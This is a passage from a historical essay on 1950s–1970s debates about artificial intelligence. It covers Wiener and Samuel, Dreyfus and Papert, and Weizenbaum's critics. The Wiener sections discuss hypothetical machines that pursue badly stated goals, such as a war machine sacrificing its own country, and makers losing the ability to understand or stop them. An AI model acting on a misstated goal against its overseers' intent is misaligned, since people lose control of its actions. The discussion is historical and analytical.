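In his 1960 reply, Samuel added that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. This would not have troubled Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who created the Logic Theorist. They argued that a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer, with genes as the first program and experience as the input. If they were right, the fact that a machine's behaviour comes from its program and data does not show that it lacks purposes, because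 something similar is true of people.

David Johnson and Arthur Kobler had recently warned in *Science* that people might leave important decisions to computers, and that military systems might react too fast for the officers nominally in charge. Burck replied that a company that gave up its responsibility to a machine would be an easy target for smart competitors. This is a fair answer to the bottle factory example, since other owners would learn from one owner's bankruptcy to count their stock. It is a weaker answer to the war machine example, because few people might survive to learn from the mistake.

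### From 1949 to 1964

Samuel thought that Wiener had once been more sensible. He returned to the dispute in March 1981 with *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), a commentary on Wiener's 1952 paper of the same name, which he found "level-headed" on the whole. In that paper, Wiener held that machines were far less complex than people. He wrote that the danger from them was only that of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not that of an independent will. He thought the age of the machine might even be one of the great periods of prosperity and culture if people put human beings above the means of production.

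According to Samuel, Wiener later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". Samuel judged these fears "largely unjustified" and thought it ironic that Wiener had died too soon to learn this.

Wiener had reasons to take a darker tone in 1960 than he had in 1952. Hong (2004) reports in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* that the number of general-purpose digital computers in American manufacturing grew from seven in 1951 to 7,500 within ten years. Nuclear weapons had also multiplied, and Samuel had written a program that learned to beat him.

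But Wiener's central worry predated the calm 1952 paper. In 1949 he drafted an essay for *The New York Times*, which the editor turned down. In an extract in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, he already retells *The Monkey's Paw* and predicts that machines will do what we ask, "not what we ought to ask them to do". The 1952 paper looks like a temporary softening, and even there the danger lies in human stupidity. The 1960 article differs from these earlier writings mainly in its passage about slaves.

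By February 1964, a few weeks before his death, Wiener was putting nearly all the blame on people. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interviewer asked him whether computers might someday get the upper hand. He said they might, and that the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness". He described "a worship of gadgetry" and said people wanted to leave decisions to machines. If people turned out to be less smart than their machines, he said, that would be "suicide", not assassination by the machines. He thought people used computers intelligently in only 10 per cent of cases.

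Wiener had described these "gadget worshipers" in his book and suggested that some people also want a machine to make a dangerous decision so that they will not have to answer for it. A device that nobody fully understands but everybody presumes to be objective suits this purpose well.

He did not want people to stop building computers, and he thought that nobody could undo the knowledge of how to build them. What they could do was hold back from using a machine in particular situations. He also had some practical advice:

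- Ask military computers what would happen if we pressed the button in many different circumstances, and when not to press it, instead of asking them when to press it.
- Keep a means of taking over. Wiener said that he would hate to ride in the first automobile steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could grab when it headed for a tree.
- Do not rely on "failsafe" designs alone. Engineers can make a pump fail by emptying itself instead of exploding, because they know that pumps explode. They cannot do this for a danger that nobody has recognised.
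- Where nobody can write down the measure of success, let a person supply it. Wiener doubted that linguists could state complete rules for a good translation, so he proposed that an expert translator should teach the machine by correcting its exercises, much as developers now use people's ratings to train language models.

While discussing translation, he also proposed an automatic test. One machine translates an English text into Danish, another translates it back, and somebody checks whether the result is equivalent to the original. He called this test necessary but perhaps not sufficient; two machines that left the text in English would pass it.

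Wiener wrote that a machine that seeks goals will not necessarily seek ours unless we design it to, and that in designing it we must foresee every step of the process. This is his most ambitious demand, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument, because designers cannot foresee every step if they lose an effective understanding of what their learning machines do. His advice to keep a hand on the controls is more modest and more consistent with what he had said about feedback.

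### Where the two men part

Wiener and Samuel agreed about more than their tone suggests. Neither disputed that the checkers program had beaten its author, or that a person had given it its goal. Both expected machines to become far more capable. Their views on whether machines have a will were also close, because a literal-minded machine has no more will than the enchanted broom in Wiener's fable. Samuel's objection that a machine is not a genie addressed the one fable that didn't fit Wiener's argument.

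Wiener and Samuel disagreed about what follows from the fact that everything in a machine comes from people. In Samuel's terms, the war machine's decision to sacrifice its own country is a "subsidiary intention", which the machine derives, using the programmer's rules, from the programmer's intention to win. Wiener could accept that description. It identifies who is to blame for the disaster but does not make the disaster less likely. Samuel's reply is reassuring only if programmers understand their machines well enough to notice such a consequence and reject it in time. Samuel believed they would, since they could not have built the machine otherwise. Wiener believed that the machines' learning and speed would keep programmers from understanding them in time.

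Samuel's program gives some support to both Wiener and Samuel. Samuel did not know the right weights when he wrote it, and the program found weights good enough to beat him, so he evidently did not need to understand winning play to build it. But he had chosen the features himself and could study the result at leisure. His explanation of why he lost weakens his case, however, because if a person needs years to repeat an analysis that the machine makes in seconds, nobody can check the move before the machine plays it.

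Samuel's 1981 verdict also proves less than he thought. Computers had done a great deal of good by then, as he said, but Wiener had never denied that they could. Wiener's warning applied to learning machines that act on a badly stated purpose, in matters where people cannot step in soon enough, and few if any such machines were at work in 1981. Samuel himself noted that the automatic factory, as Wiener had imagined it, was "still not fully realized".

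Scoring Wiener's claims depends partly on which ones Samuel denied. Samuel plainly rejected the claim that makers would lose their understanding of what they had made, so an informed contemporary disputed Wiener on that point in print. In his best-known passage, Samuel also denies that a machine has purposes of its own. That doesn't answer Wiener's claim about badly stated purposes, because the machine in Wiener's bottle factory example doesn't need purposes of its own.

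## The view that digital computers cannot be intelligent: Dreyfus and Papert's reply

Wiener and Samuel disagreed about whether people could control very capable machines, but both expected such machines to come. Hubert Dreyfus thought they would not come from digital computers. He gave his reasons in an informal talk in August 1964 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, which issued a written version as *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965). In it, he complained that philosophers were debating whether robots could love or be conscious, as if intelligent robots were already on their way. He asked the more modest question of how far programmers could get a digital computer to do what children and some animals do, such as play games, solve simple problems, read sentences and recognise patterns.

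A digital computer represents everything with separate states, such as switches that are on or off, and moves between them in definite steps. An analogue computer uses quantities that vary continuously, such as voltages. Dreyfus thought the brain worked at least partly with such quantities.

### Early success, then stagnation

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and compose music of real aesthetic value. With two years left, Dreyfus compared claims like these with the results in four fields:

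| Field | Early success | Claim | Situation in 1965, according to Dreyfus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game playing | A program at Los Alamos beat a weak chess player on a reduced board | A computer would be world champion by 1967 | A program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves |
| Problem solving | The Logic Theorist proved theorems, and the General Problem Solver solved puzzles | In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who had built a geometry program, expected machines to prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years | The three years had passed without such theorems, and Newell had admitted that most problems in organising these programs were unsolved |
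| Translation | Anthony Oettinger produced a mechanical dictionary in 1954 | Fully automatic, high-quality translation was near | Five government agencies had spent about $16 million, and Oettinger called the outlook grim |
| Pattern recognition | Programs transcribed Morse code and learned to read hand-printed letters | In 1957 Edwin Reifler expected a device within about two years that would read a whole page at a glance | No machine could read varied print |

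Pattern recognition fits least well, since Dreyfus wrote that it had produced no simple early successes. In the other fields, results did fall short of their promise, and Dreyfus judged them against the researchers' own expectations.

Slow progress can mean that a problem is hard, or that the method will never solve it. Dreyfus suspected that AI's method was at fault. He wrote that the first man to climb a tree could claim to have made progress towards the moon. He also compared AI researchers to alchemists, who kept trying to turn lead into gold because they had started so well, by distilling quicksilver from what looked like dirt. These comparisons don't show which kind of difficulty AI was in. To show that, Dreyfus had to find something that people do and that programs could not.

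### Three human abilities

He found three such things. He called one of them fringe consciousness and illustrated it with a chess player thinking aloud. The player says, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended, the Rook," and then works through the moves that might exploit this. Dreyfus called this second stage "counting out" and agreed that computers could do it. He thought the player had noticed the rook because cues from the whole board, of which the player was only dimly aware, had drawn his attention to one area. Dreyfus called this "zeroing in". The player had not checked every piece and its possible defenders, since players seem to consider fewer than 100 positions before a move.

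Simon answered that the player had been counting out unconsciously. Dreyfus asked why the player would then switch to a slow, awkward conscious method instead of continuing unconsciously until he found the best move. One possible answer is that a quick, rough process is good enough to pick out a promising area but not to choose a move.

Another ability was telling the essential from the accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a program that planned its solutions to logic problems. It had twelve rules for changing one expression into another, of which they classed eight as essential, such as the one that turns "P or P" into "P", and four as inessential, such as the one that turns "P or Q" into "Q or P". The program first solved a simplified problem that ignored the inessential changes, then used that solution as a plan. Dreyfus pointed out that the researchers had sorted the rules before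 the program ran, and in his view the sorting was the part that took insight. A second program to sort the rules would need its own way of telling what was essential, and somebody would have to supply that too.

The last ability was tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" can mean "press up against me" when said to a child in a crowd, and "stand one mile away" when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Even in context the phrase is imprecise, but the listener makes it only as precise as the situation requires. Dreyfus also borrowed an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a machine translation researcher. A boy is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because they know how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to give a computer all the facts of this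 kind that people know.

Dreyfus added that a computer that had to settle every meaning exactly would face a circular problem. The meaning of each word depends on its context, but the context consists of other words whose meanings the computer must also settle.

### Four classes of intelligent activity

Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activities into four classes, according to whether they call for these abilities:

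| Class | What it involves | Examples | Could a digital computer do it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Associationistic | Links learned by repetition, where meaning and context do not matter | Memorising nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Yes |
| Non-formal | Meaning and context that nobody has made explicit | Riddles, ordinary language, recognising varied or distorted patterns | No |
| Simple formal | Explicit rules and manageable calculation | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, reading a typed page | Yes |
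| Complex formal | Explicit rules but too many possibilities to work through | Chess, Go, difficult theorems | Only to a small extent |

Dreyfus held that programmers could handle the associationistic and simple formal classes of tasks. In his view, AI researchers had done well at these easy tasks and wrongly assumed that further progress of the same kind would lead to the others. He recommended combining people with computers in the meantime. He thought a chess player would be formidable if he zeroed in on promising moves himself and left a machine to count out the alternatives.

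The boundary between checkers and chess seems hard to defend, because both have explicit rules and far more possible games than any computer could examine. Dreyfus granted that the difference between simple and complex formal systems need not be absolute, but said that in practice it became a difference in kind.

### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, who would soon publish the book on the limits of the Perceptron with Marvin Minsky, replied to Dreyfus in an angry draft memo at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He accused Dreyfus of almost always getting his facts wrong. He also accused him of treating his own failure to imagine an algorithm (a step-by-step procedure that a computer can carry out) as evidence that none existed, which Papert called the "unthinkable fallacy".

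The charge works well against the supposed circle of word and context. Papert compared it to a pair of equations:

x + y = 101
x − y = 99

In a pair of simultaneous equations, the value of x depends on y, and the value of y depends on x. By Dreyfus's reasoning, nobody could begin solving them, yet adding the equations gives x = 100, and then y = 1. Dreyfus had also argued that a program could not fully define "danger" in chess, because the definition would eventually have to mention danger again. Papert replied that programmers define things in terms of themselves all the time. To find 3 factorial, for example, a program multiplies 3 by 2 factorial, which it finds from 1 factorial, which it finds from 0 factorial, which is 1 by definition.

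Papert also found a case in which Dreyfus was wrong about existing programs. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Dreyfus had written that a machine scanning the lines point by point would register them as equal. According to Papert, some real programs misjudged the lines in the same direction as people do, because a program has to examine the space around a line to recognise it as a line.

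Papert called another mistake the "superhuman human fallacy". Dreyfus had argued that a computer betting on horses must either consider endless facts or leave some out, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod, and would then sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. But people leave such facts out too. The argument shows that a computer would be fallible, which is no reason to deny it ordinary intelligence.

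Papert disputed Dreyfus's statement that a program could explore all possibilities in checkers to a depth of as many as twenty moves. He estimated that an average position has about seven legal moves, which gives roughly 8 × 10¹⁶ sequences. At a million sequences a second, a computer would need about 2,500 years to explore them. Dreyfus may have meant only that some forced sequences can be followed that far, but Papert pointed out that this is also true of chess. Either way, the two games differed only in degree. Papert thought this typical of Dreyfus, who never asked whether a computer with a million times the capacity might succeed where the "puny machines" of the 1950s had failed.

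Papert also denied that AI had stagnated. Dreyfus had taken most of his examples from an anthology published in 1963, so it was not surprising that he saw little recent progress. And as a science matures, its researchers work on parts of a problem. Papert noted that by the 1960s, important contributors to aviation could not have built a whole aeroplane.

These replies seriously weaken Dreyfus's arguments for impossibility, but they do much less to show that success was close. Solving two equations is easy because somebody has already written them down, but nobody had written down how the meaning of "pen" depends on the size of toy boxes. Papert admitted that ambiguity was a serious practical problem in programming computers to understand speech and text. He thought intelligence came from a great deal of knowledge and operations on it, so he saw the main obstacles as a lack of money and talented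 people. He was just as scornful of people who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected or self-organising machines.

### The chess game

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". Papert then arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and it beat him soundly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game, with Dreyfus's remark as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction.

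This is a fair reading of that one sentence. Dreyfus had even mentioned a program that beat a beginner. But he had also said that the boundary of what computers could do might be near, and he had used the weakness of chess programs as evidence. Papert therefore argued that if Greenblatt's program was a significant development, Dreyfus had put the boundary in the wrong place. If it was not significant because it fell short of the world championship, he argued, then computers might reach ordinary human ability in many fields without crossing Dreyfus's boundary.

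In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) acknowledged that a chess program had beaten him and called himself "a rank amateur". He added that the program had lost every tournament game it had played in the previous two years. The game gave little support to Simon's forecast, since his ten years had passed without a computer becoming champion, but it showed that a program with no fringe consciousness could beat a person who had it. Even if Dreyfus's account of how people play chess is entirely correct, we cannot infer from it how well a machine can play.

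### Four assumptions, a situation and a body

By 1972 Dreyfus had more evidence of trouble. A report distributed by the National Academy of Sciences in 1966 had found no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and Newell had given up work on the General Problem Solver. Dreyfus now asked why researchers remained so confident, and attributed four assumptions to them:

- Biological: at some level, usually that of nerve cells, the brain works in separate steps, with something like on/off switches.
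- Psychological: the mind works on pieces of information according to formal rules.
- Epistemological: people can formalise all knowledge, so that whatever they understand can be put in terms of logical relations.
- Ontological: the world consists of facts that are independent of one another, and everything relevant to intelligent behaviour can be broken down into elements that do not depend on the situation.

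Dreyfus thought the evidence was already against the biological assumption. A nerve cell either fires or does not, but if the rate of firing carries the information, the brain is using a continuous quantity. The psychological and epistemological assumptions are easy to confuse. Even if people do not follow rules when they speak, a programmer might find rules that produce the same speech. Dreyfus therefore had to argue against both assumptions.

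Dreyfus's main argument was that rules need further rules to say when they apply. A knife means one thing at dinner, another in surgery and another in a fight, so a program must know the context before it can interpret the knife. But it can recognise the context only from the objects in it, and which of those objects matter depends on a wider context. A programmer could write out a hierarchy of contexts, but to match human flexibility he would have to state everything he takes for granted as a human being.

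Dreyfus argued that people avoid this regress because they are always already in a situation, rather than starting from bare facts. They carry the situation over from the moment before and update it as things happen. What matters to them in it depends on their needs, which depend on having a body. He also thought that people recognise patterns through a vague anticipation of the whole, which comes from being able to move around and handle things. Simon expected engineers to automate a flexible central nervous system long before flexible senses and limbs. Dreyfus asked what would happen if the work of the nervous system depended on the limbs. Computers were already good at logic, once thought uniquely human, but bad at recognising patterns, which animals do well.

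The knife example raises a real problem, since any intelligent system needs some way to tell what is relevant, but it does not show that only a body can provide this. Dreyfus wrote that there was "no reason to suppose" that a world organised around human bodies and needs was accessible by any other means. He was treating the lack of a known alternative as evidence that there is none, which is close to the reasoning Papert had complained about.

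### Rule-following programs or all digital computers?

Dreyfus made two claims that should be scored separately. The narrow claim is that programs that apply explicit, hand-written rules to explicit facts will not master ordinary language, varied patterns and everyday situations. The broad claim is that no digital computer will master them.

In 1965 Dreyfus plainly made the broad claim that digital computers cannot be intelligent. He wrote in his summary that significant progress in the non-formal and complex formal classes "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and that the brain was the only prototype for them. In the conclusion he told researchers to think in the short run of cooperation between people and digital computers, and "only in the long run of non-digital automata". Papert quotes an equally clear statement from 1967 that intelligent behaviour "cannot be exhibited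 by a certain kind of computer: the digital computer".

Dreyfus conceded that if the brain obeys the laws of physics, a digital computer with enough time and memory could in principle solve the equations that describe it. He thought this was no help in practice, because nobody knew the equations and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long.

Dreyfus's 1972 book is less consistent. He wrote that the brain might be wired like a large array of randomly connected nerve cells, such as a perceptron. A digital computer could simulate such a network, he wrote, but the program would be "in no sense a heuristic program", meaning one that follows rules of thumb, as Simon's did. He also asked whether a computer might start like a child and learn to be intelligent. He answered that this went beyond existing psychology and computer techniques, and that he was concerned only with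 current attempts to program adult intelligence directly. Yet elsewhere he wrote that a digital machine could not simulate human needs, because those needs are indeterminate and the machine has only determinate states.

Dreyfus's arguments support his narrow claim, about programs whose rules people write, much better than his broad claim about all digital computers. The regress of rules is a problem for someone who has to write the rules. To extend it to every digital computer, Dreyfus needed the premise that everything such a machine handles must be explicit and unambiguous. Papert had already found the flaw in that premise. A program can treat "x" as a definite symbol while the number it stands for remains unknown. Today's language models run on digital computers, and nobody wrote their rules, so they can refute the broad claim without bearing on the narrow one. Anyone who calls Dreyfus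 prescient, as Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh did in 2014, should say which claim they mean.

### Taube, Lucas and Searle

Other writers also argued that machines have limits. Mortimer Taube, an American librarian and information scientist, argued in *Computers and Common Sense* (1961) that computers can carry out only formal procedures, and that projects such as machine translation would fail because language is not formal. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), relied on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas argued that a person can see that this statement is true, although a machine based on such a system cannot prove it, so no machine is equivalent to a mind. Turing had already answered a similar objection. Taube and Lucas argued for limits on what machines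 can do, whereas John Searle, an American philosopher, argued only for a limit on what they can understand. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Searle argued that the man understands none of his answers, even if they are as good as a native speaker's, so running a program is not enough for understanding. Good machine translation would therefore be evidence against Taube's argument, but no level of performance could be evidence against Searle's.

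## The view that some tasks should not be given to machines: Weizenbaum and McCarthy's reply

Joseph Weizenbaum thought that people should keep certain tasks from computers, including some that computers might do well. His case against AI, unlike Dreyfus's, did not depend on computers failing. He came to this view after watching people use a program he had written.

### How ELIZA worked

Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) described a program that let a person converse with a computer in typed English. The program had no knowledge of the subject being discussed. It looked for keywords in the user's sentence and rearranged the sentence around them. A separate file, the script, contained the keywords and their rules. The best-known script, DOCTOR, parodied a Rogerian psychotherapist, who draws patients out largely by reflecting their statements back to them.

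Suppose a user types "It seems that you hate me."

1. ELIZA reads the sentence from left to right, looks up each word in its dictionary of keywords and finds "you".
2. It tries the patterns stored under that keyword. One of them is (0 YOU 0 ME), where each 0 stands for any number of words.
3. This pattern fits, and it splits the sentence into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
4. The pattern comes with a rule for building a reply, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), where the 3 stands for the third part of the sentence.
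5. ELIZA types "What makes you think I hate you".

ELIZA does not use the meaning of "hate" here. If the user had typed "It seems that you blorp me", ELIZA would have responded, "What makes you think I blorp you?" If he had left out "me", the pattern would not have matched, and ELIZA would have tried others. The last pattern under "you" matches any sentence that contains the word. When ELIZA finds no keyword, it makes an empty remark or goes back to something the user typed earlier.

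Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a therapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, so they supplied most of the program's apparent intelligence themselves. Weizenbaum expected the illusion to end once people knew how the program worked. He opened his paper by saying that a program's "magic crumbles away" when someone explains it plainly enough.

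### What ELIZA's users taught him

In the introduction to his 1976 book, which the magazine Computers and People (1976) reprinted, Weizenbaum described three reactions that shocked him.

The first came from psychiatrists. Kenneth Colby and his colleagues wrote that, after further work, a program of this kind might treat several hundred patients an hour in hospitals that were short of therapists. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined rows of booths where people could talk to a computer psychotherapist for a few dollars a session. Weizenbaum had assumed that a therapist must share in the patient's experience to help. He wondered what psychiatrists thought they were doing with their patients if they believed a simple parody captured the essence of their work.

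He was also startled by how quickly people became attached to the program. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording everyone's conversations overnight, people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. He concluded that even short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to credit a conversational program with understanding or feeling is now called the "ELIZA effect".

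"Delusional" is a strong word for what Weizenbaum saw. People can want to keep a diary private without having delusions about it, and *The Limits of Computation*, an article on ELIZA and Weizenbaum's book, mentions that ELIZA's conversations also left a printed record. The two stories show that people will confide in a program they know to be a program, but they are weaker evidence that people believed it understood them.

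The third reaction was a widespread belief that ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language. Weizenbaum had argued that no general solution was possible, because even people understand each other only within contexts they partly share. He concluded from this reaction that the public would make bad decisions about technology, since those decisions depend more on what people imagine a machine can do than on what it can do.

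### Programs that nobody understands

In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) turned from an easily understood program to ones that no one could understand. He first described two programs that he admired, both of which rested on explicit theories. Dendral encoded more chemistry than many chemists with doctorates knew, and Mathlab encoded more applied mathematics than many mathematicians knew. A user who thinks Mathlab has given a wrong answer must either find a programming error or disagree with a piece of mathematics, which he can look up.

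Weizenbaum wrote that governments and armed forces relied on programs that rested on no theory, "enormous patchworks of programming techniques". He had in mind the Pentagon's war games and the systems that selected targets in Vietnam. Teams wrote such programs over many years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time anyone used them. By then, no single person or small group could understand how they worked.

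Weizenbaum credited this point to Wiener and quoted his 1960 warning that understanding may come too late. Wiener blamed the machines' learning and speed, but Weizenbaum saw the problem even in patchwork programs that did not have to learn anything, because people had written every line of them. This counts against Samuel's view that the makers of a capable machine must understand it very well, since a large team can build something that none of its members understands.

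Weizenbaum concluded that people make decisions by rules that no one knows explicitly, and that these rules become almost impossible to change, because any large alteration is likely to stop the program from working. For example, a programmer might add a rule to a targeting program to correct for an error in the maps. If the maps are later fixed, but the programmer has left and nobody knows what the rule is for, the rule will stay because other parts of the program may depend on it. The program will then shift targets to the wrong place. Weizenbaum's own example was the operating systems of certain large computers. Nobody liked them, but too many people depended on them for anyone to get rid of them.

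Weizenbaum's most quoted sentence is "No human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says.'" His father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written". Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine its human author and disagree with him. He thought that the Pentagon's systems had no authors in this sense, and that nobody therefore had any basis for challenging them.

Taken literally, the sentence conflicts with the rest of the article, where Weizenbaum insists that computer scientists, like everyone else, are responsible for what they do. It makes more sense as a description of institutions in which officials defer to the program and nobody can find a person to blame for the result. Wiener had suspected some people of using machines to escape blame, but Weizenbaum's policy makers need no such motive, since they may sincerely believe they are still making policy.

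The article contains little direct evidence for this claim. Weizenbaum did not follow any single decision through a military system to show how responsibility was lost. The one accident he described in detail was a programming error that destroyed 117 weather balloons at once in September 1971. It is evidence that software mistakes can have large effects, but not of who answered for them. He wrote that only censorship kept people from learning about similar accidents with weapons, which may well have been true, but he gave readers no such case to examine.

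Weizenbaum wanted computer scientists to be modest in their claims, to make the limits of their systems "brilliantly clear" and to turn down some kinds of work. He called the excuse that somebody else would do the work anyway "thoroughly immoral".

### Judgment and calculation

Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, has the subtitle *From Judgment to Calculation*. People can calculate how many of something there are, or which plan scores highest on a given measure, but they need judgment to decide what is worth counting. Weizenbaum thought that people increasingly treated calculation as the whole of reason, and he quoted the political philosopher Hannah Arendt on policy makers who "did not judge; they calculated".

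Weizenbaum's example of a proper task for a machine was an automatic pilot, which keeps an aeroplane on a course somebody has already chosen. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes his contrast between this and a computer that interviews psychiatric patients and writes up their profiles. He accepted that engineers could build such a computer, but asked whether anyone should use it.

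Weizenbaum made fewer claims about the limits of computers than his reputation suggests. In 1972 he thought physicians and chemists might be conversing with computers in natural language by the end of the decade, which was too early. In the book he wrote that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He also wrote that it would be wrong to argue that computers cannot do something solely on the grounds of "our present ignorance", an argument close to the one Papert had accused Dreyfus of making.

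His argument for refusing some tasks runs roughly as follows:

1. People learn to understand human affairs by living a human life, in a human body and among other people.
2. A computer may also learn from experience, but its experience must be different.
3. Its intelligence will therefore always be alien to human intelligence in certain human matters, however great it becomes.
4. Judges and psychiatrists deal with such matters.
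5. So people ought not to give these tasks to computers, even if computers sometimes reach the correct decision.

The fifth step does not follow from the others. A male obstetrician will never know what giving birth is like, but he may still be the best person to deliver a baby. Weizenbaum also needed a moral premise, and he supplied one when he wrote that a computer would decide on grounds "no human being should be willing to accept". He also held that people are dehumanised whenever someone treats them as less than whole persons.

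Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist and Nobel laureate who worked with computer scientists at Stanford, found the first three steps persuasive. Lederberg (1976) agreed that compassion and judgment need a lifetime's experience of being human, and added that people should hold their human leaders to the same standard. He thought most of Weizenbaum's other arguments about the limits of AI were assertions of personal faith.

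Weizenbaum also stated a weaker rule, which The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* quotes: because nobody knows how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". This rule would lapse if somebody learned how, so a reader can accept it without accepting the permanent ban implied by his argument from alien intelligence.

### McCarthy's question and Weizenbaum's answer

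John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and led Stanford's AI laboratory, reviewed Weizenbaum's book in 1976. His best point was to ask why anyone should object to a machine providing psychotherapy if it cures people.

McCarthy accepted that computers should not do what nobody should do, but he saw no other tasks that were right for people and wrong for machines. Suppose a clinic has one therapist and 200 people on its waiting list. A program treats all 200, and a year later they have recovered as often as the therapist's own patients. Anyone who wants to switch the program off owes those people an explanation of what it has done to them that is worse than their illness. Calling the task improper is not enough, because Weizenbaum and McCarthy agreed that somebody should sometimes practise psychotherapy.

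In the version of his review that Physics Today (1977) printed, McCarthy acknowledged that Weizenbaum put no limit on what computers could do, except on tasks that required understanding people. He complained that Weizenbaum condemned some experiments and applications as "obscene" without claiming that they were dangerous or would fail. In Physics Today's *Book-review complaint* (1977), a reader objected that the magazine had chosen McCarthy to review a book that criticised his work.

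Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, answered the question about cures by comparing computer therapy to prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the brain. Lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, but it harms the patient and perhaps the surgeon. He feared that computer therapy would necessarily lead patients to see themselves as mere objects. Surgeons must view a patient with detachment while operating, he wrote, and many come to see everyone that way, including themselves. He believed that patients should never be pushed into taking that view of themselves.

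The lobotomy comparison supports McCarthy's position almost as much as Weizenbaum's. Doctors could discover the harm lobotomy did by looking at their patients, and McCarthy could agree that a program with similar effects had not cured anyone. The fear that patients would come to see themselves as machines is also a factual claim, which researchers could test by asking patients how they see themselves before and after treatment. Weizenbaum's stories about ELIZA's users give it little support. The users treated the program as a person, and nothing in the stories suggests that they came to think of themselves as machines.

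Weizenbaum had a better answer in the same reply. He believed that machine therapy would change people's idea of what a human being is, and that the change would be "prohibitively costly to human culture". If so, it would harm everyone, and the recovery of 200 patients does not settle whether the therapy is worth that harm. But the harm would be very hard to measure, and Weizenbaum did not say how anyone could recognise it. He also said he could not see how such a system could cure people in any "sufficiently encompassing" sense of the word. If a cure is defined that way, no clinical result could count against his view.

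### Buchanan's explainable programs

Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist, had helped create Dendral, one of the programs Weizenbaum admired. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) accepted much of Weizenbaum's factual case. He agreed that programs are hard to understand, which he called "a great shortcoming", and that managers had handed some of their responsibility to technology. But he thought computer scientists could address these problems. He argued that a program becomes less dangerous if it can show its line of reasoning from problem to solution and answer questions about its assumptions. A competent manager understands the basis of the program's decisions and is willing to override them, and so can accept responsibility for the result.

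Buchanan also questioned the moral premise, arguing that it is sometimes better to treat people as anonymous, as in voting. He added that if scientists gave up every project with irreversible side effects they could not entirely foresee, as Weizenbaum recommended, they would have to give up almost all interesting research. Weizenbaum told his readers to listen to an inner voice and say no when it told them an act was wrong. Buchanan replied that nobody else can hear that voice, so the public needs to know a scientist's reasons.

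His remedy answers the 1972 article well, because it would give people a basis for challenging the machine, but it does not answer the book. Even if a computer could explain perfectly why it gave a criminal a particular sentence, in Weizenbaum's view it would still be relying on grounds that no one should accept. The remedy also suits symbolic AI best, since a program that applies written rules can list the ones it used, whereas a neural network can show only its weights. Weizenbaum (1976) told Buchanan in an email that September that the review was too deep to answer without considerable thought, and that he would not find the time.

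Lederberg expected that some problems would need programs too complex for people to write out in detail, and that these would grow from a simpler starting program. He did not suggest that these programs could explain themselves. He wrote that people should treat each one as an experiment and trust it only as far as experience supports it, however clever its original design.

### Which claims could events refute?

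Sarasin (2022) finds three intertwined arguments in Weizenbaum's book: a critique of technology and science, a moral argument, and a psychological argument that came from ELIZA. No event could refute the moral argument. Even if computers passed fairer sentences than judges for a hundred years, it could still be true that people should not let them. Nor could any event refute Weizenbaum's claims that people should treat one another as whole persons and that "someone else will do it" is no excuse.

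Weizenbaum's claim that a computer's intelligence must remain alien is almost as hard to refute as a moral claim, though it isn't one. He allowed that an alien intelligence might reach correct decisions, so a computer's good performance would not be evidence against him, just as it would not be evidence against Searle.

His other claims are open to evidence:

| Claim | What would count against it |
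| --- | --- |
| People quickly form emotional ties to simple conversational programs and overrate them | Most users stay detached and describe the program accurately |
| Large programs outgrow anyone's understanding | Their operators can explain a decision in time to act on the explanation |
| Such programs become too entrenched to change | Organisations regularly rewrite or replace them |
| Nobody answers for what the machine decides | Inquiries trace its decisions to particular people, who bear the consequences |
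| Machine therapy makes patients see themselves as objects | Patients' views of themselves do not change in this way |
| Governments and other large organisations will use speech recognition to spy on private conversations | They have the technology and do not use it for this |

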